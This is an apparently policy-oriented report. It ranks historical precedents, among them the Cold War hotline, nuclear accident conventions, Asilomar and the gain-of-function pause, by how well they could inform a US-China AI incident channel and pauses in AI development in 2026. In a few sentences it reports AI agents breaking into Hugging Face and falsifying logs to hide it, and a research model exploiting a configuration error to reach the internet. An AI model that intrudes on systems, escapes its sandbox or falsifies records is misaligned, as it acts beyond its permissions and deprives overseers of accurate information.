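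A historian offers to study whether the condition holds. If her answer is right 80% of the time, the probability that she says yes is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 44%. After a yes, the probability that the condition holds is 0.32 ÷ 0.44, or 73%, so A is worth 7.27 and the government switches to it. After a no, it stays with B. On average the government gets 0.44 × 7.27 + 0.56 × 5 = 6.0, which is 1.0 more than it would get without the study.

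| | No study | Right 55% of the time | Right 80% of the time | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the condition holds after a yes | – | 45% | 73% | 100% |
| Choice after a yes | – | B | A | A |
| Average result | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Value of the study | – | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

A study that is right 55% of the time contains some information, but it has no value for this decision. Even if the historian's answer is yes, A is worth only 4.5, so the government chooses B either way. In this example, a study has to be right more than 60% of the time to have any value. A study of a secretive government's motives, based on the other side's archives, could easily fall short of that.

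A study is also worth less if officials might ignore the result. If there is a one in five chance that they act on it, the 80% study is worth 0.2. Nobody knows these numbers in advance, and one study can inform several decisions, so the calculation is mainly useful for spotting projects that couldn't change anything.

Aird's 2020 list proposed ten history topics without trying to rank them this way: growth and progress; the collapse and recovery of societies; social and intellectual movements; efforts to regulate technology; the spread of nuclear and other weapons; past predictions; the widening of moral concern; efforts to represent neglected groups, such as future generations; how long totalitarian regimes might have lasted; and the harm done by people with traits such as sadism or narcissism. He described the list as a starting point that he had written quickly, with almost no background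 in academic history.

Most of these topics are whole fields, and only those on regulation and weapons deal directly with controlling dangerous technology. But Aird also noticed that people without historical training had written brief analyses of such topics, that others had possibly based big decisions on those analyses, and that nobody had followed up with more rigorous work.

The six precedents below are narrower.

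| Precedent | AI decision it could inform | Best unused evidence | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1963 hotline and the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement | How to design the US-China incident channel | Records of calls between Washington and Beijing, including unanswered ones | High |
| Conventions on nuclear accidents after Chernobyl | Which AI incidents states must report | Radiation measurements set against official notifications | High |
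| American laboratory exchanges with China and Russia | How the two countries' experts could compare safety tests | Memories of ageing participants | High and urgent |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Whether to accept promises nobody can check | Mostly in closed Russian archives | Medium |
| International control of aviation | Whether to create an international AI authority | Open archives in several countries | Medium |
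| INTELSAT | Whether to build a consortium for advanced AI | European and company records | Low, except for one question |

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

Three of the six are relevant to a decision officials are making now. The United States and China first discussed an emergency line for AI in 2023. When their delegations met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Officials revived the idea of an emergency line in spring 2026, after Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic, alarmed both governments.

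On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan, but left chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Five days later the White House announced that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using "SI" for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed this the next day in almost the same words, but wrote "AI" instead of "SI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would qualify, or what each side would tell the other (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

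Officials said little more about the channel over the next two months. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerts (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

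Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details of the channel had yet to be settled. The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

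In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one likely trigger for an alert is an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Governments might exchange alerts every few weeks under Triolo's threshold, but might go years without one under Chan's.

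### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement

The American and Soviet governments set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. It was a teleprinter link, because written messages leave time for translation and thought. They first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet forces nearby might otherwise have misread the flight. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance. The hotline evidently worked for sending messages, but it is harder to show that it prevented a war.

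In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on encounters at sea. Their ships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships twice in two days. The two navies agreed not to aim guns or missile launchers at each other's ships, to signal their intentions, and to meet every year to review incidents. They set no minimum distance between ships, although the Soviet side had wanted one. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success" in 1985, and American officials reported fewer serious incidents after it. But relations had improved in the early 1970s, and the annual meetings gave both navies a new reason to record incidents, so comparing counts before and after 1972 could overstate or understate the agreement's effect.

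A less famous agreement from September 1971 may be the best model for an AI channel. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. Unlike the hotline memorandum, this agreement specifies what a government must report, including incidents it doesn't understand. That matters for AI because agents may hide what they did. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. If governments had to wait for a full explanation before reporting an incident, the warning could come too late to be useful.

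The American-Soviet record is a poor guide to whether Beijing would answer American calls in a crisis. The United States and China agreed on regular talks about safety at sea in 1998. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and American diplomats said that for hours they could not get anyone in Beijing to take their calls. China cancelled a round of the maritime talks in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

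The most useful question here is why Chinese officials do not answer the crisis line. They may lack permission to say anything until the leadership has decided on a position. They may stay silent to express anger. Or they may think that a reliable line makes it safer for American forces to operate near China, when Chinese leaders would rather discourage such operations. If permission is the problem, the two governments could agree in advance on what a duty officer may say, but that would help much less if silence is a deliberate signal.

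A researcher could test these explanations by listing every known attempt at urgent contact since 1998, including the successful ones. If officials were waiting for permission, delays should have been long even when China had no complaint, and should have shortened once the leaders had met. If silence was a protest, Chinese officials should have answered quickly in crises where they had nothing to protest. American call records could show who called and when, though researchers would have to ask the government to release some of them. Chinese archives on these crises are closed, but retired officers and diplomats from both countries still meet at unofficial conferences.

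This study should come first. Officials are still deciding how the channel will work, and even a partial answer could change who staffs it. The answer may also show how to protect the channel from other disputes. The American and Soviet navies kept meeting annually through most of the Cold War's later crises, while disputes over Taiwan have repeatedly disrupted US-China military talks. Bessent kept chips out of his proposal, but the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

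Regular contact may matter as much as the line itself. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The annual naval meetings after 1972 support this view, but nobody has separated the effect of the meetings from the effect of the rules. Minutes of the meetings could show whether officers settled complaints there that the rules alone had not prevented.

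### Reporting accidents after Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told nobody abroad. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Moscow admitted the accident only under Swedish pressure, and gave a full account in August. In September states adopted two conventions at the IAEA, one on early notification and one on assistance. The drafters could work quickly partly because the agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985.

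The comparison of warning events counts the conventions as a success because states adopted them quickly. For an AI channel, it matters more whether states then reported their accidents.

The notification convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could be significant for another state's radiological safety. It sets no numerical threshold for "significant", so the country that had the accident is the first to judge whether it qualifies. The convention does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily.

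An episode in 2017 shows how a duty to report radioactive releases can fail. In autumn, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that does not occur naturally, but no government reported a release. In 2019, a large group of scientists led by Olivier Masson concluded that the most likely source was a nuclear reprocessing plant in the southern Urals. Russia denied that the plant was the source. Even if it was, Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report the release, because the levels in Europe were too low to endanger health.

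One case like this can't show how often states fail to report radioactive releases, but a researcher could estimate the rate because releases leave evidence that doesn't depend on the government responsible. She would list every release since 1986 that monitoring networks detected in more than one country, then check whether the responsible state notified the IAEA, how long it took, and whether another country found out first. The list should include releases by private firms, such as the caesium that escaped from a Spanish steelworks in 1998. Much of the monitoring data is in scientific papers, but access to some of the IAEA's notification records might require permission. Records of the July and August 1986 meeting in Vienna where experts drafted the convention might also explain why it has no numerical threshold.

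The priority is high because the evidence is obtainable and the designers of the AI channel face the same choice. If states reported almost everything despite the vague wording, American and Chinese negotiators needn't spend months on a definition. If states mostly reported what their neighbours had already detected, a vague duty would achieve little for AI, because outsiders may not be able to trace an incident to its source. Swedish instrument readings and the wind direction pointed to the Soviet Union within hours, but the victim of a break-in by an AI agent may notice the damage without learning which company, or even which country, the agent came from.

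Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to them, a condition taken for granted in the nuclear conventions. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl plant, and the Soviet government knew about the explosion within hours. The US government might learn of an accident at an American AI company only when the company chose to report it.

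### Laboratory exchanges with China and Russia

Bessent's hope of exchanging testing methods has a direct precedent in the American laboratory exchanges with China and Russia, which began in 1994 and covered how to guard nuclear material and verify compliance with agreements. The programme with China had funding for the equivalent of only about 2.2 full-time staff, but it built a model storage site in Beijing. The Americans supplied cameras, encrypted locks and a barcode system, and the Chinese supplied the building, the fencing and instruments for measuring nuclear material. Committees from both governments approved every topic in advance.

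China's main nuclear test institute turned down a joint experiment on detecting underground explosions, apparently because the data could have revealed how powerful its past tests had been. AI developers might likewise refuse a joint safety test if the results would show a rival what their unreleased models could do.

The Russian exchanges produced a possible way to inspect weapons without revealing secrets, called an information barrier. Equipment measures a sealed container but hides the measurements, showing the inspector only a yes or no answer to a question such as whether the container holds weapons-grade plutonium. American and Russian scientists demonstrated a working system at Los Alamos in 2000, but no treaty has used it. An AI version might show an inspector that a training run had stayed below an agreed size without revealing the data or the code. The inspector would still have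 to trust the equipment, which is harder when it runs complicated software that one side wrote.

The Cox committee's accusations ended the programme with China, while the programme with Russia ran until 2005. Historians know fairly well what the scientists did in each, and participants have written at length about the Russian side in *Doomed to Cooperate*, a collection that Hecker edited in 2016. Historians know much less about whether Chinese facilities adopted what the scientists had practised in Beijing or the model site remained a demonstration. Cost was a serious obstacle, so even a good technical exchange may have changed very little.

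Only the participants may be able to answer that, and there is little time left to ask them. Nancy Prindle, writing while the programme was running, reported that the Chinese scientists who took part in 1997 and 1998 were all either over 60 or under 30, because the Cultural Revolution had removed much of the generation between. The older group would now be at least in their late eighties. The younger ones are approaching 60 and may have decided what to do with the methods afterwards.

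Recorded interviews would cost far less than a full history and could begin at once. Chinese participants may be unable to speak freely about nuclear sites, but questions about how they learned to work with the Americans are less sensitive. The American participants could also explain which topics the committees rejected and why, which can't be learned from records of approved topics alone. That would help officials who have to decide what AI researchers may discuss.

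### The Biological Weapons Convention and the secret Soviet programme

After the talks in Shenzhen, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Bessent did not describe a way to check compliance. Outsiders could not check it by watching a missile launch, because they can't see whether an officer or a program chose the target.

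The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a warning about promises like this. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it and was one of the three governments that kept the official copies, yet it expanded its weapons programme in the following years. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 President Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the military was responsible. The standard history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas (2012), documents the institutes and their work in detail.

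The reasons for the decision are less clear. Soviet leaders may have signed in bad faith, because a treaty without inspections would restrain only their rivals. They may also have believed that the Americans were cheating. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff suggested that American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports that the American programme was continuing. Inspections might have helped if those reports influenced the decision, by showing Soviet leaders that American laboratories had stopped, but if the leaders never meant to comply, inspectors would at best have caught them sooner.

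The advice for AI depends on which explanation is right. If suspicion drove the Soviet programme, the United States would gain from letting Chinese officials verify some of its restraint, even without equal access in return. If bad faith drove it, such access would mostly give away secrets.

The Politburo and military files from the early 1970s, which could settle why Soviet leaders began to cheat, are closed. The papers of Vitaly Katayev, an official in the Communist Party's defence department, are open at the Hoover Institution in California, and researchers have already used them to learn how Soviet leaders discussed the programme in its last years. But researchers can't determine the earlier leaders' motive from them. Without the closed files, a new study would have trouble being right about motive more than 60% of the time.

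The priority is therefore medium, despite the importance of the question. A smaller project that needs no Russian documents could still be worthwhile. The false American reports that Garthoff described must have passed through American files, and their release would establish what Moscow was told and when. If the reports reached Moscow only after the decision to expand, they could not have caused it.

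### Proposals for international control of aviation

Between the world wars, governments worried about aircraft much as they now worry about advanced AI. Aircraft were commercially valuable and improving quickly, and many people expected them to destroy cities in the first days of a war. Reformers proposed international ownership of airlines, an air force under the League of Nations, or both.

At the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in February 1932, France proposed placing large civil aircraft under international control and reserving the heaviest bombers for the League of Nations. A British draft of 1933 aimed to abolish all military aircraft, on condition that states found an effective way to supervise civil ones. It allowed bombing for "police purposes" in remote regions, which would have let Britain go on bombing rebels in its empire. Germany left the conference in October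 1933, and the negotiations soon failed. Australia and New Zealand revived the idea of international control at the 1944 aviation conference in Chicago, where they proposed international ownership of the main air routes. The other states preferred national airlines and created an organisation to set common standards.

*Technological Internationalism and World Order* (Zaidi, 2021) covers much of the history of proposals for international supervision of civil aviation, and shows how the same ideas returned in the plans for atomic energy. Historians know the proposals and their supporters well, but it is less clear why supervision failed. Negotiators said that a state could quickly convert airliners into bombers, so a ban on bombers would be worthless without control of airlines. The ease of conversion may have been a real technical obstacle, or a respectable excuse for governments that wanted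 to keep their air forces.

The answer would also test Vaynman and Volpe's theory, which counts aircraft among the technologies whose military and civilian uses are easy to distinguish. If delegates in 1932 really could not tell a transport from a potential bomber, aviation was hard to distinguish at that date, and their failure to reach an agreement supports the theory. If they could tell them apart, something else prevented an agreement.

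A researcher could compare what delegates said in Geneva with what their air ministries advised in private. If the ministries thought conversion was slow and easy to detect, the public argument was probably an excuse. The League's archives are online, and British, French and German government records from the period are largely open, so the evidence from several sides is unusually good, and far better than for the Baruch Plan.

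Aviation is also a useful check on predictions of catastrophe. In the late 1930s British planners expected bombing to kill about 600,000 people in the first two months of a war with Germany. Bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole of the Second World War. The planners were badly wrong about the speed of the destruction, although bombing did go on to devastate cities such as Hamburg and Tokyo. The case can therefore help show how governments behave when experts overestimate a danger, which can't be learned from dangers that turned out as feared.

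Aviation is still only a medium priority for now, because a study would inform a choice that the major powers are not seriously considering. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI and would not permit it, Veja and VOA reported. A finding about 1932 is very unlikely to change his mind. If a later administration considered an international authority, this would become one of the best studies to have ready. It would take a year or two to write, and a doctoral student choosing a subject today could reasonably pick it in case that happens.

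### INTELSAT

INTELSAT's founding members were mostly American allies. The Soviet Union sponsored a competing organisation, Intersputnik, but by 1979 was also using an INTELSAT ground station. One reason was the US-Soviet hotline, which a 1971 agreement moved to satellites, with one circuit running through INTELSAT.

After 1964, European members of the consortium resented Comsat's control of the network and suspected the company of steering contracts to American firms. Launches and other major decisions already required 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American share. Under permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, Comsat's share of the votes fell from about 60% to 40%, and it began to give up its role as manager. The United States used its early lead to get the organisation it wanted, then gave up part of its control to keep its partners. Anyone designing an AI consortium would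 want to know how much control it had to give up, but no government is close to creating one, and Forethought has already covered the main history.

The narrower question of how the United States controlled satellite launches deserves attention sooner. INTELSAT shared ground stations widely, but until 1983 all its satellites were launched from Florida, and the United States restricted exports of launch technology because it could also help a country build missiles. In the early 1970s, the United States would agree to launch the French and West German Symphonie satellite only if the two countries did not use the satellite to compete commercially with INTELSAT. Europe went on to develop its own rocket, Ariane.

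French officials often cite the dispute as the reason for Ariane. They may be right, but France was developing rockets before INTELSAT existed and might have built a similar one anyway. Cheap access to satellites could also have delayed other countries' programmes by making it harder to justify building their own rockets. The records of Europe's early space organisations, held in Florence, should show what ministers expected from Ariane when they approved it in 1973. If they had been ready to cancel or postpone the project until the Americans set their condition, that condition probably helped to create a competitor.

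American chip policy raises a similar question. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, as China tries to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. France was an ally with a much smaller programme, so a study of Ariane couldn't show whether he is right about chips, but it could show which parts of a restriction push a customer to become a competitor, and whether the customer does so because the product is unavailable or because the supplier attaches conditions to it. A few weeks in the archives would be enough to find out whether the ministers' papers discuss this.

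## Precedents for pausing or restricting research and products

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They wrote that competition puts intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. One copy lists 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had each slowed down alone, but only for days or weeks.

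Biologists and governments have tried longer pauses, and the US government once restricted a digital product for about two decades.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI first paused part of its training in August, after the attack on Hugging Face. It paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of this three weeks later. In an earlier review, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs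 (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

On 30 November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and that Amodei said he would extend the delay if security was still unsatisfactory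 in January.

Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. But the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real. This doesn't show how much later the next model will arrive.

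A company can pause without anyone else's consent, but whether a pause can spread across an industry probably depends on how many actors have to stop, how much they would lose, whether anyone would notice if one carried on, and whether they have agreed what would end the pause.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned him to object, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Berg consulted colleagues and put off the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had found an easier way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria.

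In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that increased with the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the field, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

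People often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can spot a danger early and deal with it. Grace investigated the episode in 2015 to check that story and interviewed Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore, according to MIRI's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015). The story combines two claims, that scientists stopped and that stopping made people safer.

The first claim is probably true, but it relies heavily on the organisers' word. Vermeer quotes a 2008 statement by Berg, who had led the moratorium, that academic and industrial laboratories "universally observed" it. Nobody had inspected the laboratories. A later incident shows that a breach could go unnoticed for a while. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified, and the public found out months later.

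The second claim is much weaker, because the risk proved small. NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978, and no known epidemic has come from this kind of experiment, so the moratorium probably prevented no disaster. It could still have been the right decision, since nobody knew in 1974 that the risk was small, and the wait lasted only about seven months. But the evidence came later, partly from experiments in which NIH scientists put a mouse virus's DNA into bacteria and found that the DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. A short pause in AI development may likewise give people time to write rules but not to learn how dangerous the technology is.

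Another objection is that few laboratories were involved. Fredrickson describes a field that largely regulated itself and shared a professional ethic. The researchers also had little money at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, but the first company founded to exploit it, Genentech, only started in 1976. This limits the lesson for AI more than the size of the risk does.

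The organisers also kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. That probably made agreement easier, because the participants, most of them molecular biologists, only had to decide how to do the experiments safely. Vermeer notes that five Soviet scientists attended and joined the consensus. Their government had recently decided to bring molecular biology into its secret weapons programme, so their agreement did not show what the Soviet Union would do. American and Chinese AI researchers could agree on safety rules with just as little effect on their militaries.

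The conference also did not settle the matter with the public. Fredrickson describes five years of hearings, draft laws and attempts to stop the research in court. He became director of NIH a few months after Asilomar and had to defend the guidelines, so he had reason to see this as a damaging quarrel, though residents of a town with a new laboratory might have seen it as overdue consultation.

It is still unclear whether every laboratory stopped, and how colleagues would have known if one hadn't. Laboratory notebooks, enzyme orders and the interviews that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded in the 1970s could help answer these questions. At least four of the five organisers have died. The case is a medium priority for deeper study, because historians have covered the conference well and the field was so unlike the AI industry. There are few comparable cases, even on a generous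 count. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* (2015) defines an "Asilomar" as a moratorium that scientists call for until they can meet, and finds at least two, with several other contenders.

### Gene-edited babies

CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of editing genes, made it practical to alter human embryos in ways their descendants would inherit. In March 2015 two groups of scientists, one of which included Berg and Baltimore, called for restraint. That December an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and there was "broad societal consensus". In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to resist HIV. A third gene-edited child was born the following year. He had broken Chinese regulations, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

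The most obvious difference between 1974 and 2018 is that many more people could do the work in 2018. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each laboratory independently has a 99% chance of complying. The chance that all of them comply is then 90% for ten laboratories, 37% for a hundred, and 0.004% for a thousand. A breach could therefore have occurred in 2018 even if biologists were just as disciplined as in 1974.

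For the same reason, it is harsh to call the germline case a failure. The recombinant DNA moratorium only had to last seven months, while the restraint on edited embryos has lasted more than eleven years with one publicly known breach, though others may have been kept secret.

The condition for going ahead was also vague, because nobody could say when society had reached a broad consensus. In 2017 the US National Academies listed strict criteria under which clinical trials might be acceptable. Critics thought an ambitious scientist could claim to have met them. Vermeer puts more weight on ethics. The participants at Asilomar argued mostly about safety, whereas people who agree about the safety of editing embryos can still disagree about whether anyone should do it.

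Several American scientists knew of He's plans, so secrecy can't fully explain what happened. Some advised him against going ahead, but none made the plans public. They may have felt bound by confidentiality, doubted that he would go through with it, or not known whom to tell. He's trial was closed, so the best sources on why they kept quiet would be interviews and correspondence from Stanford and Rice universities, which both investigated members of their staff.

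This question deserves high priority because employees would probably be the first to know if an AI company broke a pause. If He's acquaintances kept quiet because nobody had authority to receive a report, creating a body with that authority could help a lot. It would help much less if they kept quiet out of loyalty.

The germline case may also soon show how private funding affects restraint. Since late 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that use edited embryos, and China made implanting them a crime in 2021. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. Later that year an American company, Preventive, announced about $30 million in funding to research the method.

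### The funding pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new abilities, and the controversial kind makes dangerous viruses deadlier or easier to catch. In 2011 two teams altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced that they would halt such work for 60 days while governments discussed it, but the halt lasted a year.

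In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It asked scientists who already had grants for such experiments to pause them voluntarily. Surveillance and most vaccine research continued. The pause affected 21 projects, but NIH later let ten of them proceed. The policy did not cover work that companies or other governments paid for.

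The government had said from the start that the pause would end when it adopted a new policy. The pause ended in December 2017, after more than three years, when the health department introduced case-by-case reviews of risky experiments before NIH funded them. The department reviewed only a handful in the next five years. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and a replacement policy within 120 days. The White House missed that deadline. NIH meanwhile suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis.

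The scope of the pause proved hard to settle. In 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, an American research group, whether its experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan fell under the pause. The group argued that they didn't, and NIH agreed, on condition that the group stop and report if a hybrid virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with one hybrid had become sicker than those infected with the original. EcoHealth disputed this. NIH also said these viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have become it.

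Anthropic faces the same difficulty with its 14-day rule, which exempts research on safety and security. Teaching a model to find software flaws, for example, can both help defenders and make the model more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research is exempt. NIH was at least separate from the researchers, but it still relied on them to describe their own work.

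We know what the government announced, but not how the pause changed the 21 projects. Some scientists may have dropped the risky experiments, while others may have redescribed them or found other funding. A historian could compare the original grant proposals with NIH's letters and the papers that followed, and investigate why ten projects received exemptions. Many of these records could be requested under freedom of information law, and most of the scientists are still available to interview. The study wouldn't require counting the accidents that the pause prevented, which nobody can do. It has the highest priority of the four because officials and companies are writing exemptions for AI now and the evidence is available.

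### Export controls on encryption

Until the 1970s, governments were almost the only users of strong encryption. The US National Security Agency (NSA) then tried to stop academics from spreading it, which provoked congressional hearings. In 1979 the NSA began discussing the problem publicly with academics and won their support for a limited review of research papers, as Vermeer describes. The United States also classed encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. Most of these restrictions ended in 2000.

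By the mid-1990s, software for export usually had a 40-bit encryption key, which has about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible values. In 1995 a French student broke one in eight days using about 120 computers. The version sold in the United States had a 128-bit key, which has 2^88 times as many possible values, far too many to search.

Vermeer concludes that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users could still get it. PGP, a free encryption program released in 1991, soon spread abroad. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. This count doesn't measure how many people used them. Most people probably kept whatever encryption came with their browser, so the controls may have worked best on people who had no particular reason to hide anything.

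American software companies lost some sales to foreign competitors, and their customers abroad got weaker protection. Ordinary users remained at risk after the controls ended, because many websites and browsers still supported the weak "export-grade" keys. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick both sides of a secure connection into using these keys. More than a third of the encrypted websites that browsers trusted were vulnerable. Vermeer also links export-grade encryption to flaws discovered in 2023 in a radio standard used by emergency services.

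This history is most relevant to AI models that anyone can download, since neither a government nor a developer can recall a copy. It is much less relevant to models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can tighten or lift a restriction for everyone at once. The danger of leftover weaknesses also depends on how long a product stays in use. An AI model may be obsolete within a year, but a weakness in a shared technical standard could last for decades.

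The main unanswered question is how much intelligence the NSA gained from the controls, and most of the evidence is classified. A historian could use old software and early surveys of websites to estimate how many people used strong encryption, but that would cover only the controls' drawbacks. Further study is a low priority unless the NSA releases more of its records.

### What an industry-wide AI pause would need

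The table compares the four precedents with the AI pauses of 2026.

| | Who had to stop | Money at stake | Could outsiders see a breach? | What would end it | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small, mostly publicly funded field | Little at first | Mostly through colleagues | A conference | Medium |
| Germline editing | Many laboratories and clinics | Little until recently | Rarely before a birth | Safety and a vague "consensus" | High |
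| Gain-of-function research | 21 federally funded projects | Mainly grants | The funder could, in part | A new federal policy | Highest |
| Encryption | Software exporters | A great deal | Yes for sales, rarely for copying | Nothing agreed in advance | Low |
| AI training, 2026 | One company at a time | A great deal | Hardly at all | The company's own judgement | – |

AI resembles recombinant DNA in having few leading developers. On 12 September the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But if five companies each independently had an 80% chance of keeping to a pause, the chance that all five did so would be only 33%. It could be lower still, because a company that suspects a rival of carrying on has a reason to resume, whereas He Jiankui's experiment gave other scientists no such reason.

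That suspicion does more damage when money is at stake. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. Amodei wants a law that would place independent evaluators inside companies. Evaluators who could see training schedules and computing use could reduce the uncertainty about American rivals, and would make a breach harder to hide than it was in 1974.

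A pause also needs conditions for ending it that someone other than the paused company can check. OpenAI proposes that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass successive thresholds of capability. The gain-of-function pause suggests that officials should expect disputes about what counts, and the 60-day flu moratorium suggests that they should also expect delays, which a company might tolerate much less well than a university laboratory.

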